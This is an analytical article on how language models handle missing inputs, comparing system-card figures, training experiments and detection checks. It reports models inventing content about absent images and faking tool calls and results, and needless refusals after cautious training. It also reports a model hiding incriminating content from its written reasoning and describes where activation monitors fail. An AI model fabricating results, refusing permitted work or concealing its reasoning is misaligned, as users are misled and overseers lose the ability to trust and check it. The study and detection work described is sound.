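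Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models answer incorrectly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left about half unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer reverses the order.

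The same arithmetic applies to the questions that Han and colleagues asked without their images. Gemini 4 Argon answered 31.4% correctly and withheld an answer on 0.8%, while GPT-6 Astra answered 19.9% correctly and withheld an answer on 48.0%. If every other reply counts as wrong, Astra overtakes Argon once *c* exceeds about 0.32. At *c* = 3, Argon would score −172 points per 100 questions and Astra −76. By this standard even Astra guesses far too often, since a model that withheld every answer would score zero.

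One objection is that a penalty deters only a model whose estimate of *p* falls when the input is missing. MedGemma stated a confidence of about 95% even for blank squares. If it acted on that confidence, it would still answer at *c* = 3, and the penalty would have to exceed about 19 points to stop it. Kalai and colleagues could reply that in training the penalty depends on the result, not on the confidence the model states. A model that loses points for answering when the image is missing can learn to stop answering. But it can learn this from the scoring rule only if some of its training tasks lack an input.

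The threshold also governs abstention, not flags. If the wording of a question about an X-ray makes one answer 90% likely, a model that follows the rule at *c* = 3 will give that answer and need not mention that no X-ray arrived. To get a flag, the scoring has to reward the flag itself. Suppose a correct flag earns *a* points, a false alarm costs *b*, and the model puts the probability of a gap at *g*. Flagging then pays if *ag* > *b*(1 − *g*), which means

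*g* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

A failed upload should put *g* close to 1, so the model should flag it at almost any penalty. The exact values of *a* and *b* matter only in uncertain cases, such as a smeared prescription.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and successful attempts earn a reward. OpenAI warns that this can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick an unreliable grader, even if the model's reasoning shows doubt. For GPT-5 Thinking, it therefore added tasks that the model could not fully complete, and rewarded the model for honestly admitting this. The tasks covered three situations in which earlier models had done badly:

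- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as no network access or far too much work.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes.
- Requests from which OpenAI had removed something important, such as the image that the user was asking about.

It then compared the new model with o3 on four tests.

| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
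|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv with the charts removed | Deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible or obstructed coding tasks | Deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Recall | 44% | 53% |

The drop on missing charts is too large to be due to chance. How much of it comes from the special training is less certain, because GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many other ways and OpenAI did not publish results for the same model trained without these tasks.

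The first three of the four tests closely resemble the training tasks, and failures on them fell by 30 to 78 percentage points. AbstentionBench, the fourth, covers many other reasons not to answer, and recall on it rose by only 9 points. GPT-5 Thinking still missed nearly half of the questions on which it should have abstained. The scales differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model learned to flag specific gaps much better than it learned to notice missing information in general.

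None of the four figures measures false alarms, so they do not show whether GPT-5 also reported charts as missing when they were there.

### Deception or unawareness?

OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. "The blue line peaks at 40" fits that definition in one sense, because it implies that the model read a chart. But as with Guo and colleagues' agents, the rates also include any answers from a model that never detected the gap. The two explanations make different predictions:

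| | The model detected the gap and answered anyway | The model did not detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Mentions that no chart arrived | Discusses the chart as if it were there |
| A looser reply format | Produces more flags | Makes little difference |
| "Did a chart arrive?" asked afterwards | "No" | "Yes", unless the question prompts a first check |
| Rewards for admitting failure | Only have to change what the model reports | Have to teach the model to detect the gap first |

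GPT-5.2's results support the first explanation for some of its answers. It attempted an answer far more often when told to give a single integer, although that instruction does not change whether a chart is present. It probably could have flagged many of those gaps. Either explanation could account for the 54% of cases in which it answered under lenient rules.

Written reasoning would be more direct evidence, and OpenAI already uses it to look for deception, but it may become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less often includes incriminating information in it. If Astra's reasoning did not mention a missing chart, that would be weaker evidence that the model had not noticed than the same omission in an older model's reasoning.

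### Why 9% is compatible with high mirage rates

In Phantom-0, leading models, including GPT-5, described non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average. This is much higher than OpenAI's 9%, but the two tests differ in several ways.

OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with reasoning, whereas Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning switched off. Their 60% is an average over models from three developers, so it is not GPT-5's own rate.

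The questions differ too. CharXiv asks about charts in scientific papers, and a question about a chart's axes or legend makes little sense without the chart. Phantom-0 includes questions that are easy to answer in general terms, such as which tissue a slide shows. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on requests with missing images, so OpenAI's test measures success on a kind of problem the model had seen in training.

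The grading rules also differed. Phantom-0 counts even a confident one-word answer as a mirage, whereas OpenAI counted replies that a classifier judged deceptive, which may not include every short guess.

The reply format may matter most. GPT-5 declined only 11.2% of the exam questions that Xun and colleagues gave it without images, and GPT-5.2 declined at the same rate when OpenAI's prompts imposed strict output rules. The 9% from OpenAI's original test is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can flag a missing chart, but a poor estimate of how often it would flag a missing image in software that demands a fixed format.

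### Missing-input tests in later system cards

OpenAI's missing-chart figures worsened after GPT-5, rising from 9% to about 34% for GPT-5.1 and higher for GPT-5.2. Part of the first increase may come from a change in the measure, because OpenAI describes the later test as counting any attempted answer. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is more convincing, since both figures come from the same test. With broken browsing tools, the two models gave deceptive answers at similar rates, 9.4% and 9.1%. OpenAI also found that the overall rate of deception in samples of real traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest overall while inventing more answers about missing images.

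OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a way of estimating deception on ordinary requests. OpenAI took anonymised conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. This better reflects what users encounter, but the overall deception rate can easily hide a rare failure. If one conversation in 1,000 lacked an image and the model invented a description every time, the rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

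The same card reports a less direct result from HealthBench, a test of health conversations, in which GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2. OpenAI reports that this made its replies more precise when the user had provided enough information, but that it did worse at asking for more when some might be missing. Its score on the criteria in question still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, so an overall score can improve while the handling of gaps gets worse.

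By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a more selective approach. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context and "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". That is the right aim, but this is a product description, not a measurement. Han and colleagues' results give the description some support, since Astra withheld answers far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

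Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucination, which includes a model claiming to have tools it wasn't given and inventing the content of missing inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in one set ask for something that requires an unavailable tool, such as running code or querying a database. Prompts in the other refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder.

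Mythos Preview avoided hallucination on 84.8% of the tool prompts and 93.8% of those with missing context. The best scores from earlier Claude models were 61.8% and 80.8%. Scores on the tool prompts had not risen steadily. Claude Opus 4.6 (26.0%) did worse than Opus 4.5 (35.1%), and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did better than both. Earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result, whereas Mythos Preview stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 89.5% on tools and 91.8% on missing context. The two-point drop on missing context is a difference of ten prompts and could be due to chance.

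These scores are much better than Claude's results in Han and colleagues' test, where Opus 4.8 almost never withheld an answer. The reasons are probably the same as for GPT-5, since Anthropic's prompts are more like ordinary requests than fixed-format exam questions. The two results differ too much for either to serve as a general rate for Claude. Gemini 4 Argon had a low rate in the same test, and it is similarly uncertain how often it would flag a missing image in ordinary conversation.

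The honesty of later Claude models can also depend on their instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often complied with system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to assert claims it knew to be false. A model instructed to describe "the attached scan" in every reply might likewise comply when there is no scan. The finding does not cover this case, but it is a reason to include misleading system prompts in tests of missing inputs.

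### Two attempts that failed

Training can also make the problem worse. Hong and Quan twice used direct preference optimisation to try to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from inventing answers about black pictures. For each pair of responses, this method makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.

In the first attempt, the preferred response was the model's response to the real picture, and the rejected one was its response to the black picture. The researchers built 3,087 such pairs from questions outside the test set. After training, the model invented an answer for 99.7% of black pictures, up from 45.8%. Its accuracy on real pictures fell only slightly, from 72.1% to 71.1%.

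Hong and Quan suggest that the model memorised the style of the preferred answers without learning to use the picture. The choice of training pairs may be a simpler explanation. They selected cases with their earlier rule for Visual Sycophancy, which misclassified many refusals as inventions. On the test set, that rule labelled 72.4% of this model's cases as Visual Sycophancy, while the corrected rule labels 25.5%. If the training questions were similar, about two-thirds of the rejected responses were refusals or remarks that the picture was black. Training would then have penalised the behaviour it was meant to encourage. In addition, no pair used a flag as the preferred response to a black picture.

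During training, the gain, the paper's measure of whether a black picture registers with the model, rose from 3.85 to 9.04. Some of this rise may only mean that sentences about a black picture became even less probable when the model is shown real pictures. Still, the result shows that a model can become more sensitive to a gap by this measure and almost stop reporting it.

In the second attempt, the preferred response was successful step-by-step reasoning, and the rejected one was the model's original invented answer to the same question. Accuracy on complex questions rose by 24 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present fell from 85.4% to 46.3%, because the model had become cautious about all of them. The model also became worse at rejecting irrelevant pictures, claiming to see an object from the question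 in 49.2% of cases, up from 15.1%.

These failures don't rule out training on responses, because it worked when OpenAI rewarded admissions of failure directly. Hong and Quan's first method instead mostly rewarded ordinary answers, and their second rewarded a style of reasoning.

### Does the training carry over, and what does it cost?

Other training experiments also suggest that models mainly learn to recognise the kinds of gap they were trained on. The models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* still had trouble with look-alike X-rays, and Izawa and colleagues' adapter failed on kinds of quantisation it had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning had more encouraging results in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, where it improved both detection and abstention.

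To properly measure whether training carries over to new kinds of gaps, researchers could train a model on missing images and broken tools, then test it on silent recordings and documents that lack the answer. Both stages would also include requests with intact inputs.

Even when training includes intact requests, a high proportion of gaps can lead to needless refusals. Suppose that half of the training tasks have a gap, and that a model meets a faint scan. Unusable scans look this faint 20 times as often as usable ones. In training, the probability that the scan is unusable is 20/21, or about 95%. In ordinary use, if only one request in 1,000 has a gap, the probability is about 2%. A model that still assumes gaps are as common as they were in training will refuse many scans that it could have read. The proportion hardly matters for a failed upload, because the evidence of a gap is so strong.

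Itai and colleagues found that the internal directions for declining harmful and ambiguous requests share a component, so training a model to decline harmful requests could also make it more likely to decline ambiguous ones. Anthropic reports that, on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It is unknown whether this trade-off in safety training affects how a model treats missing inputs.

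OpenAI's deception tests for GPT-5.4 now also count some needless questions as failures, under the category "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". Flagging a gap while still answering avoids much of this problem, because the user gets the answer even if the flag is wrong. A score that only distinguishes answering from abstaining would not reward such a reply.

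## Can a separate check catch gaps that the model does not report?

Developers can build separate checks to catch gaps that the model does not report. The simplest checks involve no AI. In the failed X-ray upload, the software that assembles the request could count the images in it before sending it to the model. More elaborate checks run the model a second time or read its activations. These can catch subtler gaps, but they usually cost more and raise more false alarms.

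### Checking the file

A basic file check has three steps:

1. If the user attached a picture, the software confirms that the request contains one.
2. It opens the file to make sure that it decodes into an image.
3. It measures simple properties such as brightness and sharpness, and stops the request if they fall below a threshold.

A check for missing images should inspect the final request to the model, not just confirm the upload. Asadi and colleagues note that an image can fail to upload, but can also be lost later, in an API pipeline or inside a larger system of agents. The check also needs a record that the user attached an image. If the user forgot to attach an X-ray, there is no such record, and the only sign of the missing image is the phrase "this X-ray" in the prompt.

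Blank pictures are easy to catch. The probes Hong and Quan trained can detect them from a model's activations, but a few lines of code that average the pixels would work too. A brightness threshold would probably also have filtered out the darkest food photographs in Ferdous's test.

Partial damage is harder to handle because the file check doesn't consider the question. It has to pass or reject the smeared prescription as a whole, even though only the dose is unreadable. For the same reason, it can't detect irrelevant or insufficient inputs. The photograph of the dog would pass because it is sharp and well lit, and so would a document that opens without an error but doesn't specify which Paris Ali lives in.

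Medical scans are a useful exception because they usually carry a header that identifies the patient and the body part, which software can compare with the patient's record. This check could catch an X-ray from the wrong patient even when a model could not detect the mistake from the image or the question.

### Asking a separate question

A check has to compare the picture with the question to find out whether the picture lacks the answer. One way is to ask the model, in a separate call, only whether the question can be answered from the picture. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested this on 300 questions about ordinary photographs. Half of the questions were unanswerable because the photograph did not contain the evidence.

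| Models | Abstained when simply asked the question | Recall when asked whether it was answerable | False alarms when asked whether it was answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three proprietary models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

Unlike Yan and colleagues' test of flawed requests, this test included answerable questions, so a model could not score well by always objecting. The models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but they objected too often.

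That is a serious problem for a check that runs on every request. If 2% of requests had a gap, only about 6% of flags would be correct at the proprietary models' rates. The false-alarm rate should be lower in ordinary use, because He and Chen deliberately kept questions whose wording did not reveal whether they were answerable. But it would have to be much lower for most flags to be correct.

### Comparing answers with and without the input

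Asadi and colleagues suggest a different signal: whether the answer changes when the image is taken away. The check works like this:

1. The system runs the question with the input and stores the answer.
2. It runs the same question again without the input.
3. It compares the answers. If they do not differ, it treats the answer as ungrounded, meaning that there is no sign that it came from the input.

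This check adds a comparator outside the model, so it works even if training never produced one inside. It compares the model's answer with a prediction of what the model would answer with no evidence. A match therefore signals a failure, whereas in the clinical account of movement a mismatch does.

Suppose a user asks which fracture an X-ray shows, and the model usually guesses a hairline fracture near the wrist when it has no picture. The table gives four invented cases.

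| What arrived | Answer with the input | Answer without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the upload failed | Hairline fracture near the wrist | Hairline fracture near the wrist | Correct flag |
| An X-ray of a broken finger | Broken finger | Hairline fracture near the wrist | Correctly passed |
| An X-ray of a hairline fracture near the wrist | Hairline fracture near the wrist | Hairline fracture near the wrist | False alarm |
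| A photograph of a dog | Broken thumb | Hairline fracture near the wrist | Missed gap |

In the third case, the model may have read the X-ray correctly, but the most likely answer from the text alone was also correct. A question that needs no picture, such as how many bones a human hand has, would be flagged with any X-ray. This kind of overlap is common in exams. In the Japanese licensing exams, for example, the check would have flagged roughly two-thirds of GPT-5's correct answers, because the model gave the same answers without the images.

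The fourth case shows the opposite error. A wrong picture can change the answer even when the answer isn't based on what the picture shows. *Mirage Probes* leaves cases with differing answers unlabelled because the new answer may come from the picture or may be another mirage. Answers can differ even between two runs without any picture, as Gemini 3 Pro's varied diagnoses of non-existent scans show. A reliable comparison therefore needs several runs of each kind, to see whether the mix of answers shifts.

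The method also becomes less informative as models get better at reporting missing inputs. If a model always replies "No X-ray arrived" when there is none, anything it says about the dog will differ from that reply, and the check will pass it. Replacing the X-ray with a different one, instead of removing it, would test such a model better.

### A heart-scan system with a mirage rate of zero

The Stanford group built this comparison into a diagnostic system for heart disease. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026) describes three expert models, one each for electrocardiograms, ultrasound and MRI, all based on the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A program called the orchestrator divides up a clinical question, sends the parts to the experts and checks what comes back:

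1. It sends three rewordings of the question to the expert and measures how well the answers agree.
2. It sends the question without the image. If the expert is about as confident as before, it marks the answer as a possible mirage.
3. It combines the agreement between rewordings with the difference between the answers with and without the image. If the resulting score is low, the system refuses or adds a warning.

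The rewordings help with unstable inventions, which might otherwise pass because they differ from run to run.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. On questions that combine several kinds of heart scan, the system was right 70% of the time, compared with 22% and 27% for the other two models. According to Asadi and colleagues, the expert models on their own invent findings about as often as the leading models do, so the system's 0% rate is mostly due to the check. GPT-5 and Gemini apparently ran without the check, so the comparison does not show how they would perform with it.

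The larger weakness is that AshleyLab's description includes no false-alarm rate. A system with 70% accuracy can't be refusing every question, but it could still give many needless refusals or warnings. The test questions make this harder to judge. Before the evaluation, the researchers used the B-Clean filter to remove questions that a model could answer without the image, which left 60% of the original set. The removed questions are the ones on which a comparison with and without the image raises false alarms. Doctors' questions will not have been filtered this way, so "preserving diagnostic accuracy", as Asadi and colleagues put it, may be harder in a clinic.

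The check also requires running an expert at least four times instead of once. Agreement between rewordings might catch most mirages with less computation, or it might catch hardly any, so it would be useful to measure how much each step contributes.

### Answering only the safest cases

The checks so far end in a yes or a no. Selective prediction uses a score instead. The system ranks all cases by the score, answers the safest share and abstains on the rest. The share it answers is called the coverage, and the measure of success is

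accuracy at that coverage = correct answers given ÷ all answers given.

If the score is useless, accuracy stays the same at any coverage. If it is good, accuracy rises as coverage falls.

Hong and Quan tried this with their two measures, the gain (how much a black picture raises the probability of remarks about blackness) and the divergence (how much the black picture shifts the answer). Each of the nine models answered the 500 of its 1,000 questions that scored highest.

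| How the half was chosen | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At random | −0.2 |
| By gain | +2.4 |
| By divergence | +4.1 |
| By a combined rule | +4.7 |

The combined rule uses the gain where the black picture did not register, the divergence where the answer hardly depended on the picture, and the sum of both everywhere else. It improves little on the divergence alone, which did better on three of the nine models. This makes sense because the divergence is a graded version of the with-and-without comparison.

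The combined rule raises accuracy by 4.7 points, but it also withholds many correct answers. The average model got about 713 of the 1,000 questions right. With the combined rule, it would answer 500 and get 380 right. The 500 withheld answers would include 333 right ones and 167 wrong ones, so the rule withholds about two correct answers for each error it avoids. Hong and Quan also report that across all cases the gain and the divergence barely predict whether an answer is correct, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56.

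The averages combine very different results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 9.5 points, Llama-3.2-11B gained nothing, and Pixtral-12B lost 0.7. Pixtral is the model most prone to Visual Sycophancy, so the method failed where it was most needed. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about input gaps, because it scored only answers about real, intact pictures.

### Monitors that read activations

A monitor that reads the model's activations can take much less compute to run, since the model computes them anyway. It is hard to make the monitor work on gaps that differ from those it was trained on.

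He and Chen trained a linear probe to recognise unanswerable questions about photographs. On new questions from the same collection, its AUROC was 0.91 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.96 with a 7-billion-parameter one. On two other collections of unanswerable questions, TUBench and UNK-VQA, the probe for the smaller model scored 0.57 and 0.56, hardly better than chance (0.5). He and Chen's own method, which retrains the model to act on the signal, barely changed these two scores.

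One reason for such failures is that test sets contain accidental clues. Some of TUBench's unanswerable questions were made by blanking out table cells, and He and Chen could identify that group with over 99% accuracy from the pictures alone. In another collection, MM-UPD, the text alone was enough for 90% accuracy. A monitor trained on such material may learn to detect blank cells or odd phrasing. But clues cannot fully explain the failures, because He and Chen filtered their own collection until neither the text nor the picture alone showed whether a question was answerable, and the probe trained on it still failed elsewhere.

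The results for text are more encouraging. The single direction that Lavi and colleagues extracted lost much less recall on new datasets than a trained classifier did. However, the best threshold varied between datasets, so anyone using the monitor on new documents would need some labelled examples to set it. All four main datasets tested the same kind of gap, a passage that lacks the answer. The direction also responded to some questions with no agreed answer, such as matters of opinion. If a monitor does not separate these two cases, its user cannot tell whether sending another document would help.

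Research on hallucination in general also suggests caution, because detectors can fail on data unlike what they were trained on. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the methods it tested beat chance on unfamiliar data. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), researchers trained two kinds of detector on two datasets and tested them on a third, where both mostly did poorly.

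Probes seem to transfer more easily between models than between tasks. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model detected invented content in another model's text almost as well as in text from the model they were trained on. A developer without access to a proprietary model's activations could therefore give its answers to an open model and probe the open model's activations instead. Nobody appears to have tried this for missing inputs, and the open model would need to receive the same request with the same input missing.

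The most accurate probes in *Mirage Probes* need activations from a second run without the picture, so they lose the main advantage of a monitor. The paper also excludes one model, GLM-4.6-flash, from its main results because it reported missing pictures too rarely to provide enough training examples. Monitors may therefore be hardest to build for models that rarely report a missing picture, even though those models need them most.

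### Choosing between the checks

| Check | Extra cost | Access needed | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File check | Almost none | The final request | Nearly all lost or blank files, but almost no irrelevant or insufficient ones | Few, mainly from the quality threshold |
| Separate question | One short run | Any model | 78–95% of insufficient photographs | 23–32% |
| With-and-without comparison | One or more full runs | Any model | High for missing images if answers are stable, lower for wrong ones | High when the text suggests the right answer |
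| Selective prediction by Hong and Quan's rule | At least one extra run | The probabilities of all possible tokens | Withholds 58% of errors on intact pictures | Withholds 47% of correct answers |
| Activation monitor | Little, once trained | Activations | High on familiar gaps, poor on unfamiliar ones | Low on familiar gaps, high on unfamiliar ones |

The file check should come first because it takes very little computing and catches the clearest gaps. But it leaves fewer gaps for the next check to find, so a larger share of that check's flags will be false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests have a gap and that 15 of those are lost files. After the file check, only five gaps remain among 985 requests. At the proprietary models' rates, a separate question would then raise about five correct flags and 310 false ones. If flagged requests are refused, the question is worth asking only if catching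 a gap does more than 65 times as much good as a needless refusal does harm. That may be true for an X-ray that decides whether someone has surgery, but for most other requests, a short warning alongside the answer is better.
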